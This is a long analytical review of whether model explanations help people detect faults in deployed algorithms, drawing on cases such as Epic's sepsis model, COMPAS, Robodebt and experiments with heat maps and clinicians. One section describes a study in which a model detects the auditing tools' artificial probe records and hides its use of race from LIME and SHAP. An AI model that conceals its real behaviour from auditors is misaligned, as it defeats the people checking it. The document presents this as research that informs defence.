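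The line of documentation also wasn't enough to expose the fault. Specialists already knew that the algorithm predicted costs, because the Society of Actuaries had compared its accuracy at doing so with that of nine similar algorithms in 2016. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs. Anyone who combined these two facts could have predicted the bias, but the manufacturer didn't act until a comparison of patients showed it.

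Outcome testing has a similar weakness, because the tester has to choose the right outcome. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity. It would also have passed the researchers' own comparison of scores with costs. They found the fault because they asked whether the score measured illness. That question is about the model's purpose, and answering it doesn't require the model's code or weights.

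### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Epic's medical records software included a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Epic's documents and other figures it had reported with health systems gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis. It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and about one alert in eight was correct.

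The researchers called this the first independent validation, although the model was already in wide use. They didn't need its weights to see that it performed badly. The fault they identified was again in what the model was built to predict. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team accepted that Epic's analysis was correct on its own terms, but objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. A billing code may not show when a patient fell ill, and a warning is only useful if it comes before the doctors know.

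Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hospital trains it on its own patients, with a clinical definition of sepsis. The change is at least grade 2. It followed several independent evaluations that found the first version performed poorly, though Epic has not said publicly that they caused it. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which anyone with the weights could have read. The second combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to read.

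Outsiders are now testing the second version in the same way. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2026 study of 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems, found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but also many false alarms and large differences between institutions. Part of the apparent improvement may depend on how researchers evaluate the model. Many use the highest score each patient received during the stay, but a nurse sees one score at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 preprint, reported an AUC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 when each prediction counted separately.

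### COMPAS and the dispute over what counts as a fault

Northpointe's COMPAS tool rates from 1 to 10 how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In Broward County, Florida, officials used it mainly to decide whether to release people before trial. In 2016 journalists obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

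Northpointe replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied about the same risk for either race. ProPublica's own figures largely supported this claim, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom the tool flagged were arrested again.

Both sides could be right because the two groups had different rearrest rates. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 500 in the first and 400 in the second will reoffend. A score flags 70% of future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group it correctly flags 350 people and wrongly flags 233, or 47% of those who would not reoffend. In the second it correctly flags 280 and wrongly flags 187, or 31%. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes equal error rates and calibration as fundamentally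 incompatible. COMPAS therefore belongs in the table only if unequal error rates count as a fault.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) pointed out that ProPublica also made a mistake with the data. The journalists kept some reoffenders who had been scored less than two years before the data ended, but dropped people scored in the same period who had not reoffended. This raised the apparent reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The mistake hardly affected the error rates that caused the controversy, but it shows that outcome testing can go wrong too.

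Nobody outside Northpointe could diagnose the disparity. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that the company shared the basics of its formula, such as its use of education and employment, but kept the calculations secret. With the full formula, an analyst could have worked out which questions contributed most to the disparity, but not which measure of fairness a court should prefer. There is no documented change to COMPAS as a result of the analysis, so the effect is grade 0. The *Loomis* ruling, which let judges keep using secret risk scores in sentencing, also concerned COMPAS.

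### Three welfare systems that accused innocent people

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, took a benefit recipient's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. Suppose a woman claimed benefits for the first half of the year, truthfully reported that she had no income, and then earned A$26,000 in a job during the second half. The software would assume she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Unless she could prove otherwise, the government would demand that she repay benefits.

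Recipients detected the fault by comparing the demands with their payslips. Once they knew about the averaging, they needed no technical skill to diagnose it. Critics had explained the problem in public by early 2017, and a royal commission later found that government lawyers had raised doubts about the legality of averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. The government continued until November 2019, when it was about to lose a case that Victoria Legal Aid supported. By then it had pursued more than 400,000 people for debts they didn't owe. Stopping the scheme is grade 3. In terms of the six steps between an explanation and a repair, people had an accurate explanation, read it and recognised the fault, but those with the power to act chose not to for almost three years.

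Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS, another set of fixed rules, to accuse people of fraud automatically. When an employer's records didn't match a claim, the system sent the claimant questions, often through an online account she no longer checked, and could treat silence as grounds for finding fraud. It also spread people's pay evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt spread it over a year. Officials could have foreseen much of this by reading the rules, but claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem through appeals and lawsuits. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings made without human involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong. It stopped the automatic findings in 2015 but kept the system for other work, which is grade 2.

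In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a machine-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check. It then demanded repayment from tens of thousands of parents, sometimes of a whole year's benefit because a form was incomplete. Parents complained, a lawyer in Eindhoven pursued their cases, and the national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL then brought the affair to national attention. In July 2020 the Dutch privacy regulator reported that the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator of risk, and called this discriminatory. The authority abandoned the model, and the government resigned in January 2021.

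The regulator deserves some credit for examining the model's inputs, since complaints could suggest that foreign parents were faring worse but could not confirm that the model used nationality directly. Even so, much of the harm came from the strict repayment rules, which would have ruined families however the authority had chosen whom to check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff who received a high-risk file were not told why the model had selected it. An explanation might have led one of them to question the use of nationality years earlier, though the officials who built the model knew about it and had not objected.

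### Studies that count many incidents

The cases in the table are too few to give a rate, and larger studies have counted only categories that resemble ways of finding faults. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classified 53% of 36 public incidents as "silent", meaning that no alarm went off and people learned of the failure weeks or months later through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. This is weak evidence because the sample is small, the paper counts the British Post Office's faulty accounting software as an AI failure, and one of its types of failure is silent by definition. The silent category also combines complaints with audits, so it doesn't show whether anyone found a fault by examining a model.

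*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a finding that people reported 38.3% of incidents in cloud-based generative AI services and automated monitors caught the rest. Monitors detect failures that engineers have thought to measure, such as a service that stops responding. They wouldn't have caught Robodebt, because the software worked as its designers intended.

The most relevant count concerns public bodies. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled, and recorded every factor that contributed to each decision:

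| Factor | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

The list has no category for faults found by reading the model. Some may still have been found that way, since a review or lawsuit can include an inspection, as Idaho's did. The study also counts reasons for stopping a system, not how faults were first found, and 18 of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, many of them on facial recognition. Of the 31 systems that governments cancelled after putting them into use, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 followed a government review or legal challenge. These figures suggest that outside pressure matters a great deal once a system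 is running, wherever the evidence behind that pressure came from.

Johnson, Andalibi and Moharana (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm. They divide the process into six phases, with discovery separate from diagnosis. Public databases record diagnosis poorly. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, note that outsiders nearly always know what a system was for but seldom know exactly why it failed, so their method relies on experts to infer likely causes. An expert's inference that a model failed because of unrepresentative data isn't evidence that anyone at the company found this by inspecting the model.

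### Faults that leave no public trace

Outsiders can find only faults that affect something they can observe. ProPublica could test COMPAS because Florida has strong public records laws, and Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to a hospital's records. Journalists and researchers without such access can't find faults by reading the model, so they mostly find them through results.

Some victims are also better placed to notice a fault than others. Robodebt victims received demands for money they knew they didn't owe, while patients passed over because of the health-risk score received no notice and probably didn't know the score existed. Other faults, like the asthma rule in the pneumonia models, don't show up even in good outcome data.

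Incident databases have similar gaps. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media, and the AI Incident Database also accepts reports from the public, so both depend on somebody noticing a harm and reporting it. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

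The public record omits faults that developers repair before release, and counting them could change which method appears to find the most faults. In an invented example, developers build systems with 100 serious faults. Before release, they find 30 by reading the models and 10 by testing them. Outsiders later find 12 of the remaining 60, all from the systems' results. The public record then contains 12 discoveries, none made by reading a model, although reading found 30 of the 52 faults discovered. An error in this direction is plausible because the engineers whom Bhatt and colleagues interviewed mainly used explanations before deployment.

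The missing cases could equally favour testing. Developers run far more tests than outsiders do, and an engineer who retrains a model after a bad result has no reason to publish that result. Aviation has long had mandatory incident reporting, with analysis of causes. AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. If developers had to report the faults they fixed before release and how they found them, researchers could compare the two methods directly.

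## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

Most of the effects documented so far are small. This may be because explanations show faults clearly enough but nobody makes organisations act on them, in which case stricter enforcement would help. Or it may be because people can't find faults from the explanations they get, in which case enforcement would mostly produce more paperwork. Real cases rarely settle this, because when nothing changes we seldom know whether there was a fault to find. In an experiment, researchers can plant a fault and count how many people notice it.

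Experiments can also test whether explanations are more useful for confirming a fault people already suspect than for finding one they don't. This matters because hospitals and lenders most need help with faults they haven't thought of.

### Heat maps that hardly depend on the model

An explanation can't be true to a model if it stays the same when someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test methods of drawing heat maps for images. They replaced the learned weights of a neural network that recognised objects in photographs with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, until none were left. They redrew the heat maps at each stage.

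The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed as they should. Those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same throughout and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model. The researchers also trained networks on handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise random answers. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of each digit, and someone who looked only at the map could have taken it for a sensible explanation.

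Suppose the head-scan company used such a method and showed an FDA reviewer a map that neatly outlined a bleed. The map might look the same even if the software had learned nothing about bleeding.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) limited this result by showing that whether a method passes depends on the images. When each image contained more than one object and only one of them determined the label, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object and passed. Developers therefore can't rely on a list of the methods that passed in 2018, and should test a method on the kind of images their model will see.

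### Explanations that disagree, and models built to fool them

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. If one method attributes a refused car loan to length of residence and another to a missed payment, the person validating the model has to choose between them, and FinRegLab's lending study found no single tool that was always reliable.

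A developer can also build a model that makes these tools give misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) did so in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. These two popular methods make altered copies of a person's record, run the model on the copies and measure how the output changes. Many of the copies are unlike any real person's record. One might describe a 20-year-old who has lived at one address for 30 years. Slack and colleagues trained a program to recognise such artificial records. Their model used race to judge real people, but switched to a harmless rule whenever the program detected an artificial record. LIME and SHAP then often attributed the model's decisions to the input used in the harmless rule.

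*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. A regulator could also compare the model's decisions about real people of different races, because the attack is only useful if the model discriminates against real people. The attack is a reason for examiners to run their own tests instead of accepting a lender's attributions.

### A planted hospital tag

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it leads someone to the fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three kinds of *spurious signals*, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it. One was a hospital tag, which they added to the hand X-rays of all the children who hadn't reached puberty. The others were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

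They checked that each model had learned the signal by adding it to images the model had put in other categories. They counted a model as faulty if more than 85% of these images then switched to the category associated with the signal, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and category.

When the researchers knew about the tag and chose X-rays that contained it, feature attributions highlighted it. The blur was much harder to detect, even for someone who was looking for it. Attributions also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, so an engineer who saw the tag light up couldn't be sure that the model was using it. The researchers measured how closely each heat map resembled a map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the bone-age model that relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61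 for a model that ignored it.

If she didn't know about the tag, she might look only at X-rays without one, and no heat map of those could highlight it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw heat maps from a method called SmoothGrad. Others saw a *concept test*, which measures how much a prediction depends on a feature the user specifies, such as stripes. A third set saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and a control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

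| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nobody without a warning clearly rejected the faulty model, whichever explanation they saw, and that people with a warning rejected it only when they had the concept test. That fits the hypothesis about suspected faults, but the median ratings support it less clearly. With the concept test, people rated the faulty model one point below the sound one whether or not they had a warning. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, so it may have made people more suspicious of both models without making them better at telling the two apart. Heat maps also produced a one-point gap in both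 groups. However, a median on a five-point scale is a crude measure, and many people would still recommend a faulty model when the gap is only one point.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenged the earlier study's measure of success and proposed a different one. It argued that explanations often do contain information about unknown spurious signals, but in a form that people tend not to notice. If so, a program that compared thousands of explanations might find faults that a person looking at ten would miss.

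### A formula that people could read

Rudin recommends transparent models because they need no separate explanation that could be misleading. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's formula helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, with either two or eight inputs, while others saw only which inputs it used.

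The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom and didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. At the end of the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, the researchers showed everyone a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment for which the formula's prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't, and those who had no model gave the lowest estimates. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national median, had the same result.

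Participants who saw the short formula were better at guessing what it would predict, but they apparently didn't use that understanding to check whether the prediction made sense. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments.

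In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual. This supports only half of the hypothesis, because the note almost eliminated the harm the formula did to people's ability to catch the mistake, but seeing the formula still didn't make them better at it than people who couldn't see it.

The participants were laypeople checking one price at a time. A validator whose job was to criticise the formula might well have asked why a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment should add $350,000. The results are therefore more relevant to a nurse or loan officer who sees a transparent model's workings while making a decision.

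### Clinicians given a biased model

In a 2023 JAMA trial, Jabbour and colleagues tested the kind of safeguard that medical regulators have in mind. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Each clinician received up to nine cases, including two without AI and six with AI predictions, three of which came from a deliberately biased model. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps with the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

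| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and that could easily be chance. The plausible range runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit is still possible, but recovering all 11 points is unlikely.

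According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians who missed the bias either didn't recognise what the maps meant or didn't think it mattered. Their failure can't be put down to unfaithful explanations or weak enforcement, since the maps showed the irrelevant features and the clinicians were free to ignore the AI.

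### Recent trials and meta-analyses

In most later studies, explanations slightly improved the average accuracy of people who already had an AI's prediction. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People given predictions and explanations did better than people with no AI, but only slightly better than people given predictions alone. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation (feature attribution, counterfactual or similar examples) made no significant difference. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles had found no benefit over the prediction alone.

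Medical results vary around that small average:

- *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports one of the better ones. The accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with AI predictions and 82.7% once they also had explanations. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.
- In a study described by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and then to 88.5% with heat maps, a further gain that may be chance.
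- Digital Health Insights describes a study in which clinicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations written by a language model and by 25.8% with the basic prediction alone. This difference may also be chance.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether people catch errors, because a good model is usually right. If an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, an explanation that persuades a doctor to accept three more correct predictions and three more wrong ones leaves her accuracy unchanged, but she misses three more of the AI's ten mistakes. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that people reading X-rays with a heat map and a verdict from the AI became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. Among students, the drop was 9.6 points. Since everyone received both the map and the verdict by the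 end, the study doesn't show whether the map made the drop larger or smaller.

Researchers often don't test whether explanations help people catch errors. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review of 20 studies of AI for scans at the patient's bedside or in a local clinic, found that 15 didn't mention explanations. Two showed explanations to clinical staff, but neither checked whether staff understood or acted on them.

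### Explanations that persuade

Language models can now write fluent reasons for almost any prediction, which may make mistakes harder to catch. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who read such explanations relied on the AI more than people who saw only its prediction. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, so it deserves little weight until another experiment confirms it.

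*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether irrelevant additions to an explanation can make a biased model seem fair. One group of participants saw an explanation that included statistics on the model's accuracy, which can be high even when a model discriminates heavily. The study found that such additions led to unjustified support for the model. This complicates explanation requirements, because a lender that has to explain its model to customers also wants them to like the model.

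A poor explanation can be worse than none. In experiments with 1,150 people, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that uninformative explanations of an image classifier made people worse at predicting its decisions.

Presenting explanations more clearly seems to help people notice a model's faults somewhat, but less than it helps them understand the model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared charts that showed how strongly, and in which direction, each input affected a biased model's output with charts that left this vague. The explicit charts improved people's understanding by 0.68 standard deviations but raised their perception of bias by only 0.22. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 59% of people with explicit charts would perceive more bias than the average person with vague ones.

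Explanations may help more when they directly address the fault people need to catch. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) gave people explanations about the fairness of an AI's parole recommendations and found that their decisions became fairer. But the experiment used a simulated AI and simulated explanations to control how biased the recommendations were. The builder of a real system would have to know that fairness was the problem before choosing this kind of explanation.

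### Searches that found a hidden fault

Explanations have helped people catch errors in some well-known experiments, which appears to contradict the hypothesis. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, trained a classifier on photographs of wolves in snow and huskies without snow, so that it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had called a wolf. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations clearly helped, but nearly half of the students had already thought of snow, and all of them had been asked to judge whether the classifier was trustworthy.

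Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to compare how an older type of image classifier and a neural network recognised objects in a standard set of photographs, and found a fault that nobody had planted. For horses, the older classifier's maps highlighted a corner of the picture containing a source tag, a line of text saying where the photograph came from. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse.

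The researchers examined the heat maps to learn how the classifiers worked, not because they suspected the tags. Ordinary testing hadn't revealed the problem because the test photographs had the same tags. In 2019 the team published a method that sorts thousands of heat maps into groups so that a person can inspect the unusual ones, which makes such a search less dependent on luck. The classifier was a research model, so correcting it would not have changed any decision about a person.

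DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected a specific flaw when they examined AI systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, in work first released in 2020. Developers had often taken images of infected patients from one source and images of other patients from another, so a model could score well just by recognising the source. The researchers trained models on such data, and the models did very well on new images from the same sources but much worse on images from elsewhere. Heat maps and altered images then showed that the models were using text markers and patients' positioning as well as the lungs. The explanations helped to diagnose a problem that the researchers had already found by knowing where the data came from and testing the models on images from other sources.

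### Suspected and unsuspected faults

The table sets out how these results bear on the hypothesis.

| Study | Did people suspect the fault beforehand? | Did the explanation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds, no warning | No | A little, but they didn't reject the model |
| Dog breeds, warning | Yes, in general terms | Enough to reject it, with the concept test only |
| Three-bathroom apartment | No | No, the formula made them worse |
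| Three-bathroom apartment, with a note | Yes | No, but it did little harm |
| Biased diagnosis models | No | No clear benefit |
| Wolves in snow | Nearly half did | Yes |
| Horses and source tags | No | Yes |
| COVID-19 X-rays | Yes | Yes, with the diagnosis |

These experiments moderately support the hypothesis. Suspicion seems to help people catch errors, but only the dog-breed and apartment studies varied it while keeping the model the same, and neither result is clear-cut. Suspicion can also help without an explanation. In three experiments with invented diseases, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found that people picked up less of an AI's bias if they had been told it could make mistakes.

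The horse tags and the asthma rule in the pneumonia study are the main exceptions. In both cases, the people who found the fault were examining the model to see how it worked, and had time to follow up anything odd. The clinicians and apartment buyers had a different task to finish, and the explanation was one more thing to look at. I think this difference in attention explains more of the results than whether anyone had a particular fault in mind. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups the same explanations of a faulty model, without warning either group about the fault, and asking one to use the model and the other to review it.

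Searches that find a fault are also more likely to be published in a journal than searches that find nothing. We know that one team noticed a source tag, but we don't know how many teams have looked through heat maps of equally faulty models and missed the problem.

The experiments show that the problem is weak tools, rather than weak enforcement, when people receive an explanation while doing something else. The clinicians were already free to reject a biased prediction, so more power to act wouldn't have helped them. Stricter enforcement could do more in a bank, where a validator's job is to look for faults, but she would need time to examine many explanations, direct access to the model to check them, and test results that show her where to start.

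## Calculating a base rate from the record

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know how many people had the chance to find it, but for real systems we have only what somebody chose to publish. The question "how often do explanations change decisions?" also has three possible meanings.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The *success rate* is the share of explanations that lead to a decision change. The *credit rate* is the share of decision changes that wouldn't have happened without an explanation. The *discovery rate* is the share of known faults that were first found through an explanation.

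Suppose a bank produces 1,000 explanations of its models in a year. It changes ten models, five of them because of an explanation. It also learns of 20 faults, and in eight cases the first person to notice was reading an explanation. The success rate is 0.5% (five changes from 1,000 explanations), the credit rate is 50% (five of ten changes) and the discovery rate is 40% (eight of 20 faults). A company that sells explanation software could accurately quote the credit rate, and a critic could accurately quote the success rate.

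Nobody can estimate the success rate for explanations in general, because lenders don't publish how many adverse action notices they send or whether a notice ever led them to change a model. It is possible to estimate a narrower success rate for close inspections, in which someone such as a bank's reviewer, an expert witness or a hospital doctor examined how a model worked. The public cases also allow rough estimates of the credit and discovery rates.

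### The tally

The table counts each system once, at the highest grade it reached, whatever caused the change.

| Grade | Systems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1990s pneumonia networks, Amazon's recruiting tool, Smart Check, JPMorgan's VaR model, SyRI, Houston's teacher scores, Dutch childcare benefit model, Robodebt | 8 |
| 2 | Münster readmission model, SCHUFA's score, Idaho's budget tool, Arkansas's care formula, Epic sepsis model version 1, MiDAS | 6 |
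| 1 | Car lenders' models, card lenders' models, Apple Card, US health-risk score | 4 |
| 0 | Dun & Bradstreet Austria's score, Uber's systems, Ola's systems, COMPAS, Epic sepsis model version 2, 2015 pneumonia model | 6 |

It leaves out the European Central Bank's review and the device recalls, because neither record shows how anyone found the faults. It also leaves out the image classifiers from laboratory experiments, since nobody planned to use them to make decisions about people.

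Fourteen of the 24 systems, or 58%, reached grade 2 or 3. We can learn little about explanations from this figure, because a system often becomes known only when something has gone wrong with it. Johnson and colleagues found a similar share, with 24 of the 40 algorithms in their study abandoned, but they chose cases partly for how well the public record documented them. They also counted a product that dozens of police departments used as abandoned if at least one department dropped it. Redden and colleagues counted each agency separately, so the 16 agencies that gave up facial recognition count as 16 cases. Both methods are reasonable, but because they differ, the two studies' percentages can't be compared directly.

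Calculating the three rates from the tally requires deciding how much credit an explanation deserves when a change had several causes. Under *strict coding*, an explanation gets credit only if people learned of a problem by reading the model or an explanation of it, and the record shows no other sufficient cause. The 1990s pneumonia project and the Münster model qualify. *Generous coding* also counts cases where such reading may have contributed. That adds Amazon, Smart Check, Idaho, the first Epic model, the Dutch childcare model and Robodebt, where test results, complaints or lawsuits were also reasons for a change.

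| Rate | Number of systems | Strict | Generous | Strict, without hospital research models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, close inspections only | 15 | 2 (13%) | 8 (53%) | 0 of 12 |
| Credit rate | 14 | 2 (14%) | 8 (57%) | 0 of 12 |
| Discovery rate | 16 | 3 (19%) | 5 (31%) | 0 of 13 |

The success rate covers the 15 systems whose rule, inputs, code or prediction target somebody examined, assuming Amazon's engineers examined theirs. For the other nine, the company kept the formula secret or critics worked from the results. The discovery rate covers the 16 systems with a known or seriously alleged fault. Under strict coding, the three discoveries are the asthma rule, the curves that doctors removed in Münster and the patterns Caruana's team noticed in 2015, though nobody has proved that the last two were faults. Generous coding adds Amazon and Robodebt, the latter because government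 lawyers had doubts about income averaging before the scheme began.

All the strict successes come from medical teams that inspected their own models before anyone used them on patients. Without those teams, every strict rate is zero. The generous success and credit rates stay at 50%, while the generous discovery rate falls to 2 in 13, or 15%. Explanations have therefore helped change systems that people already suspected more often than they have revealed problems nobody suspected.

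Johnson and colleagues' cases provide a rough check on the credit rate. People most clearly examined a disclosed rule in two of them, Idaho and Missouri. Missouri published a proposed formula for home care and invited comments, and outside researchers found that it contained logical errors and would severely cut care for many residents. Reading the formula was only part of the work, since nurses also filled out assessments for 1,200 patients so that researchers could estimate its effect. If we count Missouri as an abandonment and attribute both outcomes entirely to explanations, the rate is 2 in 24, or 8%. That is probably a little too low, because the accounts of some other cases are too short to rule out that somebody read the model.

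### What a handful of cases can show

Two successes in 15 cases could easily have been one or four by chance. A standard way to express this uncertainty is to start with a *prior*, which describes the rates that seem plausible before seeing the data, and then update it using the 15 cases.

Take an illustrative set of 20 cases with 2 successes. A *uniform prior* treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Combining it with the data gives a distribution called Beta(3, 19), where the first number is the successes plus one and the second is the failures plus one:

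mean = (2 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 3/22 ≈ 14%

The estimate is higher than the raw 10% because the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the record. The true rate has a 95% probability of lying between about 3% and 30%. Someone who had expected explanations to succeed about one time in ten might instead start with Beta(1, 9) and get Beta(3, 27), which has a mean of 10%. The choice of prior still changes the estimate because there are so few cases.

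Zero successes don't show that the true rate is zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

The statistical *rule of three* puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 15% when 20 cases include no success. For the 12 systems outside hospital research, the rule gives 25% and the exact formula gives 22%. So even if the coding is strict and these cases were a fair sample, explanations could still be decisive in one out of five decision changes.

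These limits account only for sampling error. Moving from strict to generous coding raises the credit rate from 14% to 57%, which is more than the full width of the interval in the example. The formulas also assume that the cases are independent, and 15 related cases contain less information than 15 independent ones. The 1990s and 2015 pneumonia models came from overlapping teams and data, and two of the Dutch systems became public scandals within a few years of each other.

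### Which cases become public

The worst problem is that nobody drew these cases at random. Suppose a successful explanation has a probability *s* of reaching the public record and an unsuccessful one has a probability *f*. Then:

true odds of success = observed odds × (*f* / *s*)

Strict coding of the close inspections gives 2 successes and 13 failures, an observed success rate of 13%. If successes are five times as likely as failures to become public, the true odds are 2 to 65, a rate of 3%. If they are only a fifth as likely, the true odds are 10 to 13, a rate of 43%. Nobody has measured this ratio, so the same cases are consistent with either rate. Collecting more cases in the same way would narrow the statistical interval around 13% but would not correct for the difference in publicity.

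The record is probably biased in both directions. It makes explanations look more successful than they are, because researchers can build a paper or a lecture around a discovery like the asthma rule but hardly around a search that found nothing.

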